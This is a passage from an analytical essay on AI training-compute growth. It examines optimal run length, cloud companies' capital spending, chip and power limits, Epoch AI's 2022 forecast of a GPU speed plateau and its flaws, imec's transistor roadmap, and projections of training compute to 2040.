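Hardware alone improved slowly enough to allow runs of 3.6 years. Better algorithms shorten the limit a great deal, because a developer usually has to settle on a method at the start. Epoch AI later updated the rates to 3× a year for algorithms and 1.35× a year for hardware:

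1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

The 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months. Growing budgets would shorten the limit further if developers had to buy all their chips at the start, but they can add new chips during a run.

The optimum is fairly flat, as the same formula shows:

| Length of run | Effective compute by the deadline, relative to the best |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
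| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |

Effective compute here includes the benefit of better algorithms as well as the number of operations. Extending a run from 3 months to 8.6 increases the number of operations about 2.5-fold but effective compute only 1.5-fold, because the developer has to start earlier, with older methods and chips. Longer runs have therefore raised training compute more than they have improved the models.

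The assumptions about hardware are questionable. The formula counts the whole price of the chips as a cost of the run, although the GPT-4 run used up only about a twentieth of that price and OpenAI could use the chips again. New chips also arrive in large steps, so a delay of a few months often gains nothing. Sevilla and colleagues accept that the model does not fit developers who rent a small part of the available chips, since they would do better to rent many more for a short time just before the deadline. But these objections hardly affect the contribution from algorithms, which is almost 80% of the combined growth rate in the updated version. A limit of about a year seems reasonable, even if nine months is too precise.

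A plateau in transistor density would slightly raise the limit on the length of training runs. If hardware stopped getting cheaper altogether and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the optimal run would last 10.9 months, a one-time increase of 27%.

Nobody outside the leading companies can yet tell whether runs have reached the limit, and Epoch AI notes that it has had little data on the leading closed models since early 2025. Among 38 large language models released since 2020, training time grew 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, frontier runs would last about seven and a half months in December 2026 and reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029 for that date. GPT-4, by comparison, trained for 90 to 100 days.

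Once training time stops growing, developers would have to increase the number of chips 2.6-fold a year (1.69 × 1.53), instead of 1.7-fold, to keep training compute growing 4.2-fold a year. Otherwise, compute growth would fall to about 2.7-fold a year.

### Capital spending and its limits

AI companies rent many of their chips from large cloud companies, so the growth also depends on what those companies can spend. FactSet (2026) expects Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to spend more than $690 billion on capital investments in 2026. According to Epoch AI, their spending has grown about 70% a year since 2023, which implies roughly $400 billion in 2025. The Next Web (2026) reports that analysts' forecasts for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July.

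The cash these companies earn from their operations has grown only 23% a year. Epoch AI projected that their investment would exceed this cash around the third quarter of 2026, and Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that it had already begun to do so in the second quarter. Amazon's free cash flow, the operating cash left after investment, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, even though its operating cash flow rose 30%. On Epoch AI's trends, Microsoft's investment would not exceed its operating cash flow until 2028.

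All five companies remain profitable, because accounting rules spread the cost of a data centre over its working life. They can also raise money elsewhere. Alphabet recently sold $85 billion of shares, The Decoder reports. But if they had to fund all their investment from operating cash, its growth would eventually fall from 70% to 23% a year.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Its example is Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Investors have since lent nearly all of that sum. About $34.5 billion pays for Google's chips, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic for five years. Another $15.2 billion pays for data centres.

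The terms of the debt make the example a little less reassuring. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of it. Investors in the $4.5 billion without this protection are also last in line for repayment, and they demanded 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the rest. Broadcom's income depends on demand for AI chips, so a slump could weaken both the borrower and its guarantor. The deal is good evidence that lenders will finance another year or two of growth, but weaker evidence that they would finance a sum ten times as large.

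Memory can limit growth even when money is available. Three companies supply most of the world's memory chips, and shortages have given them unusual power over prices, according to figures from the investment bank Jefferies in New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026). In a shortage, part of any extra spending goes to higher memory prices rather than more AI chips. Hourly GPU rental prices also rose about 30% in the first months of 2026.

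Expanding the power supply takes longer than filling an order for chips. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so companies have already begun most of the large sites that will open in 2028. S&P Global (2026) estimates a capital cost of $25–30 billion per gigawatt. At that price, $690 billion would pay for 23 to 28 gigawatts if all of it went into AI data centres, but the companies would still need grid connections, generators and workers.

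More efficient chips ease this limit by less than the drop in their rated power. A site typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips because servers, networks and cooling also need power, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. If a node cut chip power by 30% and everything else drew as much as before, the site's power would fall by only 15%. In practice the site would save somewhat more, because cooling would also need less power.

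### New capacity and the frontier's share of it

Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew roughly sixfold. Signs of a further slowdown since 2024 are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of Rubin in the quarter that ended in July.

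The total stock of capacity has grown faster than this, about 3.3× a year since 2022, because the total responds gradually when growth in additions slows. For example, if the industry adds 1 unit in the first year, 6 in the second, 15 in the third and 37.5 in the fourth, additions grow 6×, 2.5× and 2.5×, while the total grows 7×, 3.1× and 2.7×. If additions keep growing 2.5× a year, the total's growth will approach 2.5× a year too.

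Spending and cheaper computation together explain the 2.5× rather well. Investment by the big cloud companies grew 1.7× a year, and performance per dollar grew 1.45× before adjusting for inflation:

1.7 × 1.45 ≈ 2.5

The close match is partly luck, because the two figures cover slightly different periods and some of the investment pays for buildings and other equipment. The figures still imply a log share of about 59% for spending, near the bottom of the range for training runs. They also suggest that if a plateau stopped performance per dollar from improving while spending grew as before, new capacity would grow 1.7× a year instead of 2.5×, a loss of 41% of the growth on a log scale. That loss is more than ten times the node's direct share of 3.5%, but it is close to the worst case for a plateau's effect through performance per dollar, which doubled with Blackwell without a new node.

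Training compute has grown 4.17× a year, much faster than 2.5×, but longer runs explain most of the gap. Training time has grown 1.53× a year, so the speed of the systems that developers train on has grown 2.7× a year. A run can last twice as long on the same chips, so training compute could outgrow the supply of chips for years without using a much larger share of it. Longer runs will stop adding to this growth when they reach their maximum useful length.

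Developers can also take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the AI computing capacity in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI had roughly quadrupled its capacity each year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If both companies started from a combined 20% share and quadrupled their capacity each year while the world's total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and exceed 80% within five. If the world's capacity grew only 2.5× a year, they would need all of it after 3.4 years.

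A company can then devote more of its own capacity to a single run. The largest known data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Using all of it for 8.6 months, at 30% of its FP8 peak, would provide about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is 200 times the upper end of the range Nvidia gave for frontier models in 2025, or 3.7 years of growth at the historical rate. But the owner would have to stop using the site for customers and experiments, which now take up most of a company's chips.

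None of these shares can exceed 100%. Once developers approach that limit, their computing power can grow only as fast as the world's supply. For computing power to keep growing fourfold a year while performance per dollar rises 1.45× a year, spending would have to grow about 2.8-fold a year. From $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $21 trillion in 2030, roughly a fifth of what the world economy produces today. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth. Without that acceleration, computing capacity would still expand, since even flat spending adds new chips every year, but each year's addition would be a smaller fraction of existing capacity.

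## The 2022 forecast that GPU progress would stop between 2027 and 2035

Spending would have to grow even faster if chips stopped improving. The most explicit forecast of when that might happen is Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, from 2022. It concluded that the best GPUs would stop getting faster between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in ordinary FP32 arithmetic, excluding matrix units.

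Epoch AI used data on 1,948 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021. It started with 21 features and kept the six that tracked speed, changed steadily over time and had a plausible causal link to speed. A statistical test that penalizes complicated models then favoured using only two of them. One is process size, meaning the number in the node's name. The other is the number of cores, the small processors that do a GPU's ordinary arithmetic. The fitted formula is:

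speed in FLOP/s = 10^10.07 × cores^0.92 ÷ (process size in nm)^0.40

For example, a GPU with 10,000 cores on a 7 nm node should reach about 25 trillion FLOP/s. The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in speed on a log scale, though the number of cores alone accounts for 94%.

In this formula, doubling the cores makes a GPU 1.9 times as fast, while halving the process size makes it 1.3 times as fast. Cores doubled every 2.7 years and process size halved every 4.8 years. On a log scale, adding cores therefore accounted for 80% of the growth in a typical GPU's speed, and shrinking the process size accounted for 20%.

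Yet Epoch AI calls smaller transistors "arguably the dominant" driver of GPU progress. Both can be true because most of the extra cores would not have fit on a chip without smaller transistors. Epoch AI also warns against reading the formula as cause and effect, since GPUs on newer nodes tend to have more cores.

### Two limits and a thousand simulations

Epoch AI put the absolute floor for shrinking transistors near 0.7 nm, the width of the fin (the sliver of material that carries the current) in a transistor that researchers made in 2020. For comparison, a silicon atom is about 0.43 nm across. Since a prototype is much easier to make than billions of reliable transistors, Epoch AI treated the practical limit as uncertain, with a median of about 1.5 nm and little chance that it is above 3 nm.

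After transistors stop shrinking, designers can still add cores by building each one from fewer transistors. GPUs in the data had between 600,000 and 40 million transistors per core, and those used for large AI experiments had roughly 2.5 to 12 million. Epoch AI assumed a minimum of around 1.35 million transistors per core, again with a wide range.

Each simulation had four steps:

1. Draw a minimum process size and a minimum number of transistors per core at random.
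2. Extend the trend in process size for the most advanced GPUs until it reaches its minimum.
3. Extend the trend in core count for GPUs with many cores until each core has as few transistors as allowed.
4. Put both results into the formula to get a speed for each year.

Starting from 5 nm in 2021, a process size that halves every 4.8 years reaches 1.5 nm in a little over eight years. This roughly explains the first date in the table, which gives the results of 1,000 simulations:

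| | Best GPUs | Typical GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Time for speed to double before the limits | 2.7 years | 2.3 years |
| Shrinking stops, median | 2030 | 2034 |
| Speed stops rising, median | 2033 | 2039 |
| Speed stops rising, range | 2027–2035 | 2032–2044 |
| Final speed, trillion FLOP/s | 100–1,000 | 300–5,000 |

The forecast has typical GPUs ending up faster than the best ones, which makes no physical sense. Epoch AI attributes this to the steeper past trend for typical GPUs and trusts the forecast for the best GPUs more. But a true physical ceiling would not depend on how quickly chips approached it, so the predicted ceiling is partly a product of the extrapolation.

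### The ceiling and the chips released since

Nvidia's chips have not exceeded the forecast's ceiling, which is measured in ordinary FP32 operations per second. The 2022 H100 performs 67 trillion of these operations per second. If speed doubled every 2.7 years after that, the best GPU would pass 100 trillion in 2024, reach about 190 trillion in 2026 and pass 1,000 trillion around 2033.

Rubin, released in 2026, has 4.2 times as many transistors as the H100. If its ordinary FP32 speed had grown in proportion, it would be about 280 trillion operations per second, still well below the top of the range. The actual speed is probably lower, because Nvidia has favoured circuits for matrix arithmetic over those that AI developers use less.

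Matrix units look very different. The next table divides their dense speeds by 1,000 trillion, the top of Epoch AI's range:

| | H100 (2022) | B200 (2024) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 1.0× | 2.3× | 4× |
| FP8 | 2.0× | 4.5× | 17.5× |
| FP4 | none | 9× | 35× |

The H100 thus reached the forecast's highest speed in 2022, the year Epoch AI published it, and Rubin is 35 times as fast in FP4. This doesn't contradict the forecast, because the ceiling depends on how many transistors an ordinary core needs to do one multiplication and one addition per cycle. The H100 has more than 4 million transistors per core, counting everything on the chip. Its matrix units do about 30 times as much arithmetic in FP8 as its ordinary cores do.

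A limit on transistors would still limit AI speed, but at a higher level. Multiplying Epoch AI's ceiling by the H100's factor of 30 gives 3,000 to 30,000 trillion FLOP/s in FP8, and Rubin's 17,500 trillion is in the upper half of that range. Designers can raise the factor, as Nvidia did by widening Rubin's matrix units, so 30,000 trillion is not a firm limit. The forecast is therefore a poor guide to the speed of future AI chips, even if it is right about FP32.

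### Node names, die area and stacking

The forecast's most serious weakness is that it treats node names as physical sizes. In May 2026 imec, a Belgian research centre that develops manufacturing technology with TSMC, Intel and others, published a roadmap that runs from N2, the current 2 nm node, to A2 in about 2041 (*Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation*, 2026). The "A" stands for ångström, a tenth of a nanometre, so A2 nominally means 0.2 nm, less than half the width of a silicon atom. The gates of neighbouring transistors on N2 are actually about 48 nm apart.

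The gain in density is also much smaller than the node names imply. From N2 to A3, which is planned for 2038, the length in the name falls from 2 nanometers to 0.3. If these were real lengths, 44 times as many transistors would fit in the same area. Imec's planned dimensions imply only about 3.2 times as much logic in that area.

Epoch AI knew that process size was not a real measurement. It defended using it by showing that process size had closely tracked the smallest dimension of a transistor, so extending either trend gave similar results. But the smallest dimension doesn't determine how many transistors fit on a chip. A transistor's fin can be very narrow while the next fin is still tens of nanometres away. Transistor density would have been a better variable, since it directly measures what a new node offers a chip designer.

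Core counts are a problem too, because a larger chip has more cores even if its transistors stay the same size. The average die in Epoch AI's data roughly doubled in area over a decade. Epoch AI argued that core counts already captured this growth, because cores doubled every 2.7 years while the square of process size took 3.23 years to halve. The 3.23-year figure is an arithmetic error. Process size halved every 4.76 years, so its square halved every 2.38 years. At that rate, shrinking transistors alone would have made more than enough room for the new cores.

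The conclusion may still be right, because node names overstate how much transistors have shrunk. From the K20X to the H100, actual transistor density doubled every 3.4 years, growing more slowly than the number of cores. Larger dies probably made up some of the difference.

Epoch AI also estimated that a GPU with ten times the die area would be only about three times as fast, on the rule that speed grows with the square root of area. That rule describes a single processor that uses more transistors to do one task faster. A GPU uses the space for more cores working in parallel, so its peak speed rises almost in proportion to its area. Epoch AI acknowledges in a footnote to the same report that a GPU ten times as large could hold ten times as many cores. The limit on GPU speed therefore depends on how much silicon counts as one GPU, and TSMC plans packages of 14 reticles by 2029. Epoch AI's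 stronger argument against relying on larger GPUs is that they cost more, so the buyer gets little or no extra speed per dollar.

The forecast also omits 3D stacking, which Epoch AI lists among its limitations. It lists several others:

- Process size may shrink more slowly than before if research gets more expensive or good ideas become harder to find.
- Heat enters only indirectly, through some of the estimates of how small a transistor can be.
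- Designers may find ways to build a core from fewer transistors than any past GPU needed, especially once they can no longer shrink transistors.
- AI software may not be able to use several orders of magnitude more cores efficiently.
- Different kinds of computer, such as quantum or brain-inspired ones, would not be subject to the same limits.

### When shrinking is expected to stop

Chip designers build logic from standard cells, small blocks of transistors that each perform a simple function. A cell's width depends on the gate pitch, the distance between neighbouring gates. Engineers measure its height in tracks, the parallel lanes for wires that run across it. Multiplying gate pitch by cell height gives a unit of area that is widely used to compare logic density. The dimensions below come from Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, and the last column follows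 from them:

| Node | Expected | Gate pitch, nm | Cell height, nm | Tracks | Density gain over previous node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | current | 48 | 132 | 6 | |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 5.5 | 1.22× |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 | 98 | 5.5 | 1.26× |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 4.5 | 1.23× |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 4 | 1.25× |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 3 | 1.38× |

The main source of density gains changes around 2030. From N2 to A10, density rises 1.54×, and about 80% of this on a log scale comes from a smaller gate pitch and less height per track. From A10 to A3, density rises 2.1×, but only about 19% of this on the same scale comes from smaller dimensions, and the rest comes from removing tracks. Smaller dimensions therefore add only about 15% to density in the seven or eight years after A10, which amounts to a plateau. The exact split is uncertain because imec targets a spacing of 12–16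 nm for the finest wires at A3, slightly tighter than the table's 17 nm of height per track.

The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), another industry forecast, published by the engineering society IEEE, gives a similar date. According to Epoch AI, the 2022 edition forecast that the shrinking of basic dimensions would "slow down and saturate around 2028". *How to Identify Suitable Gate Dielectrics for Transistors based on Two-Dimensional Semiconductors* (Knobloch, Smets and colleagues, 2025) includes targets from the 2023 edition. In those targets, gate length, the distance that current travels under the gate, falls from 14 nm in 2025 to 12 nm in 2031 and is still 12 nm in 2037.

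A little shrinking may continue beyond A10. *System-Technology Co-Evaluation of A7 CFET and A10 NSFET Technologies* (2026) draws its dimensions from the 2024 IRDS and other publications. It assumes that from A10 to A7, gate pitch falls from 46 to 44 nm and the spacing of the lowest wires falls from 20 to 18 nm. These reductions would allow about 16% more logic in the same area, not counting any gain from removing tracks.

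Gate length stops shrinking near 12 nm because a shorter gate loses control of the current, so the transistor leaks when it should be off. Thinner silicon helps, but electrons move less easily through very thin layers. In *Are gate-all-around 2D CFETs the optimal architecture for the A2 node*, Xi, Gaddemane and colleagues (2026) simulated a silicon sheet 4.5 nm thick, which worked well down to a gate length of about 12 nm. A single layer of molybdenum disulfide, 0.7 nm thick, worked down to about 4 nm. Intel has made silicon transistors with gates shorter than 10 nm by thinning the silicon to about 2 nm, though the process is complex.

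Even a much shorter gate might not increase density, because gate pitch also has to include the metal contact that carries current into the transistor and the insulation on both sides of the gate. Xi and colleagues at imec found that these atomically thin materials need a gate pitch of at least 36 nm at A2, the same as silicon, and that high contact resistance cancels much of the expected performance gain.

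Actual products already differ from the roadmap. Tom's Hardware reports that Intel's 18A node, a rival to N2, has a gate pitch of 50 nm and a cell height of at least 160 nm, so its unit of area is at least 26% larger than imec's figure for N2. TSMC expects to start mass production of A14 in late 2028, so most of the increase in output will come in 2029. If new nodes keep arriving about every three years, A10 would follow in 2031 or 2032.

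The early 2030s is therefore a reasonable estimate for when dimensional scaling will end. This is close to Epoch AI's median of 2030, but partly by luck, because Epoch AI expected node names to approach the size of an atom, while engineers now expect gate pitch to stop shrinking at around 40 nm.

### How much density stacking transistors could add

Removing tracks depends largely on a new kind of transistor, the complementary field-effect transistor (CFET). Logic circuits use n-type and p-type transistors, which conduct under opposite conditions. Manufacturers now place the two types side by side with a gap between them. A CFET stacks one on top of the other, so a cell can be much shorter even if none of its parts shrink.

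In principle this could double the density. Knobloch and colleagues put the saving in cell area at about 40%, a 1.7× gain in density. Intel (2021) announced a target of 30–50%, or 1.4–2×. Imec's plan to go from 5.5 tracks at A10 to 3 at A3 would give 1.8×, but part of that gain comes from other changes, such as moving power wires to the back of the chip.

From N2 to A3, imec's dimensions imply density growth of about 10% a year, slightly more than the 8% a year for TSMC's typical chips since 2020. At 10% a year, a gain of 1.4–2× from stacking is worth about four to seven years of progress. So density could keep growing during the 2030s even if dimensional scaling plateaus, but not if manufacturers cannot make CFETs cheaply and reliably.

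CFETs are still far from ready for mass production. In September 2026, imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* reported that a new method had increased the share of working lower transistors in its test devices from 45% to 85%. This is a large improvement, but a chip with hundreds of billions of transistors needs almost all of them to work. Imec expects CFETs at the A7 node at the earliest, and says some manufacturers may instead push today's transistors to their limits at that node or build chips from several layers of circuits.

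Stacked transistors may also be no faster than today's. As cells get shorter, the strips of silicon inside them get narrower and carry less current. imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* reports simulations of a ring of 15 simple logic gates, which tested whether its speed would hold up from node to node. Matching N2's speed at A7 required reducing unwanted electrical capacitance. A5 needed a redesigned gate and an insulating wall between transistors. A3 also needed silicon crystals with different orientations for the two types of transistor, which increased the current by up to 20%.

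Heat becomes a greater problem when there are more transistors in the same area with no gain in speed. Tom's Hardware reports that heat per unit of area will rise in proportion to the number of transistors, so doubling the density with CFETs could give an AI chip much less than twice the speed.

### Older estimates of the remaining progress

Epoch AI's report cites two broader estimates of how far hardware could improve. In one, from 2021, the pseudonymous writer Veedrac argued that transistor density could probably rise another 20- to 100-fold, depending on whether manufacturers could stack layers of circuits without losing too much to wiring and power. Density rose about 1.9× from 5 nm to N2, and imec's figure of 3.2× from N2 to A3 would bring the total to roughly 6×. Reaching even 20× would require a further threefold gain, probably from stacking whole layers of logic.

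Density also matters less to buyers now that new nodes make each transistor only slightly cheaper. CFETs need more manufacturing steps, and some versions require flipping and bonding the wafer twice. Stacking could therefore keep increasing density for years without giving buyers many more transistors per dollar.

According to Epoch AI, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra estimated in 2020 that the cost of computation would level off after falling about a millionfold from that year's level. The estimate included gains from specialized chips and economic efficiency as well as smaller transistors. A millionfold gain is about 20 doublings, which would take 50 years, until about 2070, if speed per dollar kept doubling every 2.5 years.

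Epoch AI's own ceiling is hard to compare with this. Epoch AI converts the maximum speed into 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar, assuming that a GPU lasts three years. But a GPU running at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does only about 10²² to 10²³ operations in three years, so Epoch AI seems not to have divided by the price. For a $10,000 GPU, dividing by the price would give 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar.

Cotra's estimate looks optimistic compared with the others. Even if density rose a hundredfold, as in Veedrac's best case, and each transistor became a hundred times cheaper, reaching the millionfold gain would require a further 10,000-fold improvement from better designs, lower profit margins, cheaper manufacturing and longer use of each chip. Dally estimates that chip design has about a tenfold gain left.

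## Training compute to 2040 with and without a plateau

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers could probably train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. This would continue the historical growth of about fourfold a year. Epoch AI considered four limits and estimated the largest training run that each would allow in 2030:

| Limit | Largest run, FLOP |
|---|---|
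| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The data estimate covers text, images, video and audio, but not data that AI models generate. Latency is the delay as data passes through a model's layers in sequence, and it limits how many times a model can be updated in a training run of a given length. Developers can process more data in each update, but beyond some point this makes training less efficient.

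Epoch AI expects power to run short first, followed by chips. Its power estimate already assumes more efficient chips. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using 16,000 H100s and about 27 megawatts. With the same chips and methods, a run 5,000 times as large would need 135 gigawatts. Epoch AI divides this by 24 to get about 6 gigawatts, assuming a fourfold gain from more efficient chips, a twofold gain from FP8 and a threefold gain from longer runs. Without the more efficient chips, the run would need about 22 gigawatts, and Epoch AI doubts that a single campus or local grid could supply more than 10.

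In 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projected that training runs would reach about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, a thousand times the compute of the largest models in 2025. The two projections differ by only about six months of growth. The chips and other equipment for such a run would cost around $200 billion, and frontier AI's power demand would grow 2.1-fold a year. Epoch AI considered investment the greatest uncertainty. It also cited reports that frontier training runs had settled at around two months, so the threefold saving in power from longer runs may not happen.

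The limited supply of AI computing capacity is another reason to doubt that the trend can continue much past 2030. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a single frontier run used about 2.5% of the world's AI computing capacity while it was under way, and that capacity would grow 2.3-fold a year. If training compute grew fourfold a year and runs did not get longer, the largest run would need 40% of all capacity by 2030. At fivefold growth, it would need more than the world's entire capacity. But capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and if that pace continued, the largest run would need a smaller share.

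Larger projects also take longer to build. A company can rent a few hundred GPUs almost immediately, but a new data centre takes one to two years and a new factory for leading chips takes four to five. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a best guess of about one year of added delay for each tenfold increase in scale. Investors want to see returns from one stage before they pay for the next, so the delays add up. On these assumptions, a company would first own a trillion dollars' worth of computing hardware around 2035 instead of 2030.

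This slowdown is hard to see so far. OpenAI's spending on computing was growing about 2.2-fold a year when Epoch AI made that estimate, but OpenAI's president has since testified that spending would triple in 2026, to $50 billion. According to Epoch AI, however, the company's forecasts for data-centre power imply slightly slower growth, about 2.5-fold a year through 2027.

### When spending levels off

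In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov (2025), a writer on the forum LessWrong, worked out what would happen if budgets stopped growing. Nesov estimated that the speed of the largest training systems was growing 3.55-fold a year, by comparing the cluster of about 24,000 A100s that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with a site forecast to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026. That forecast was about right, since SpaceX's Colossus 2 has roughly 450,000 Blackwell GPUs if it uses no other chips.

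The 2026 system would cost $22–28 billion, and if the trend continued, its 2028 successor would cost $140 billion. Nesov considered this borderline plausible, but thought the $770 billion needed for 2030 would be out of reach unless AI had become an enormous commercial success. Without further growth in spending, compute would grow only as fast as price-performance, about 1.4-fold a year. Training compute would rise about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

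Some commenters objected that Nvidia's profit margins would shrink in a slower market. Nesov replied that eliminating those margins would cut the cost of a whole system by at most about 60%, which is equivalent to less than three years of progress at 1.4-fold a year.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), part of the background research for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superhuman, makes the most detailed assumptions about chips. It divides growth in the world's AI computing capacity into growth in chip efficiency (speed per area of silicon) and chip production (total area of silicon). It assumes that efficiency grows 1.35-fold a year and production 1.65-fold, so capacity grows about 2.25-fold. After 2027, AI chips would take up so much of TSMC's best production lines that production would grow only about 1.25-fold a year.

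On a log scale, efficiency supplies 37% of the growth before that change and 57% after it, because the other sources of growth slow while efficiency grows no faster. A plateau in transistor density would therefore take away a larger share of growth in the 2030s than in the 2020s.

Dean's forecast of chip production has held up better than the forecast of chip speed. Dean expected the industry to make the equivalent of 25 million H100s in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone will make the equivalent of 23 million, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom shipped Google chips equivalent to another 2 million in the third quarter. But Dean expected Rubin to be 2.4 times as fast as the B200 in FP16, and it is only 1.6 times as fast. The forecast attributed a factor of 1.7 to the new node, 1.2 to larger dies and 1.1 to everything else. Most of Rubin's improvement came in shorter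 number formats, which Dean's comparison left out.

Researchers disagree about how much slower growth in compute would slow AI progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) studies the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system completes half the time. In the paper's model, developers use compute both to train AI systems and to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. If compute grows half as fast in this model, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

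They applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows around 2028. AI would reach a one-month time horizon four years later than if the earlier trend continued, or seven years later if it had to succeed 80% of the time. The projected dates are less useful now because time horizons have grown faster than the team assumed. The model also excludes the possibility that AI researchers speed up progress without additional compute.

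*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) instead ties the pace of progress to a developer's research compute, so that quadrupling it doubles the pace. With constant compute, AI would still improve, and at an increasing pace as better models helped with research, whereas in the model by Whitfill and colleagues, growth in the time horizon would eventually stop. A plateau that slowed compute growth could therefore have a mild or a severe effect on AI's abilities, depending on which model is right.

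### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains its largest model on a new cluster in 2030 and on another in 2040, with the same training time and utilization. Training compute then grows with cluster spending and price-performance. If price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, it rises 16-fold over the decade.

Now suppose that transistors stop shrinking in 2032, in line with the early-2030s estimates for the end of dimensional scaling. From then on, price-performance loses a share w of its yearly gain, measured on a log scale:

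ten-year gain in price-performance = 2^((10 − 8w) ÷ 2.5)

The 8 is the number of years from 2032 to 2040. If w is 1, progress ends completely in 2032. In Dally's breakdown of Nvidia's thousandfold gain, 0.13 is the process node's share, and 0.53 is that share plus the 40% he attributes to number formats.

The table uses two growth rates for spending, 1.1× a year (2.6× over the decade) and 1.5× a year (58×). The lower rate, 10% a year, is less than half the recent growth rate of the large cloud companies' operating cash flow, and the higher rate is below the 1.7× annual growth in their investment since 2023.

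| Share of progress lost, w | Gain in price-performance | Gain in training compute, spending up 1.1× a year | Gain in training compute, spending up 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no plateau) | 16× | 42× | 920× |
| 0.13 (process node) | 12× | 31× | 690× |
| 0.53 (node and number formats) | 4.9× | 13× | 280× |
| 1 (all progress) | 1.7× | 4.5× | 100× |

If a training run uses 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, its 2040 counterpart would thus use between 4.5 × 10²⁹ and 9 × 10³¹ FLOP. At the historical rate of about fourfold a year, compute would grow about a millionfold over the decade, so every case in the table is a sharp slowdown.

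Most of the slowdown would happen even if transistors kept shrinking. Without a plateau, training compute in the example grows 1.45× or 2× a year, compared with 4.17× a year since 2018. On a log scale, slower growth in spending and training runs that no longer get longer remove between 52% and 74% of the historical growth rate. A complete plateau removes another 19%.

Increasing spending 1.5× a year instead of 1.1× raises training compute in 2040 22-fold. The difference between no plateau and a complete plateau is 9-fold, and the difference between w = 0.13 and w = 0.53 is 2.4-fold. Spending has the largest effect at these rates, but growth of 1.5× a year would be hard to finance unless AI had greatly accelerated economic growth. If a cluster costs $200 billion in 2030, its successor in 2040 would cost about $11.5 trillion, roughly a tenth of the world's current annual output. If the fastest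 realistic growth is 1.3× a year, spending changes the result only 5-fold, less than a complete plateau does. The two effects are equal when the higher spending rate is about 1.37× a year.

Timing matters too. If all progress stopped in 2035 instead of 2032, price-performance would rise 4× over the decade instead of 1.7×.

The plateau matters much more in Nesov's scenario, in which spending does not grow at all. Without a plateau, the second 2,000-fold increase would arrive around 2050. With a plateau, it would arrive around 2053 if w = 0.13, around 2072 if w = 0.53, and never if w = 1.

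### Why the smaller losses may mislead

The values 0.13 and 0.53 are shares of growth in speed per chip, while the example needs shares of growth in speed per dollar, and the two could be quite different. A new node also raises the price of each wafer, so it may contribute less per dollar than per chip. But some of the gains Dally credits to design would disappear without new nodes.

The value 0.53 also combines the end of transistor shrinking with the end of gains from number formats. Those gains have a separate limit, reached when developers run out of bits to remove, which could happen before or after transistors stop shrinking.

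The doubling time creates another mismatch. Epoch AI estimated from 470 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021 that speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. It measured speed in ordinary FP32 arithmetic, so the trend excludes gains from shorter number formats and matrix units. Subtracting a share for number formats therefore removes gains that the trend doesn't include.

The price-performance trend is measured in FP32, so the share of progress attributed to transistor scaling (w) should be too. The H100 is 17 times as fast as the K20X in this format. On a log scale, Dally's factor of 2.5 for the node accounts for 32% of that gain, and the 7.8-fold rise in transistor density accounts for 73%. With w = 0.32 or 0.73, price-performance would rise 7.9× or 3.2× over the decade, compared with 12× for w = 0.13. These shares still measure progress per chip rather than per dollar, but they fit the trend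 better. A loss of only 13% therefore seems too optimistic.

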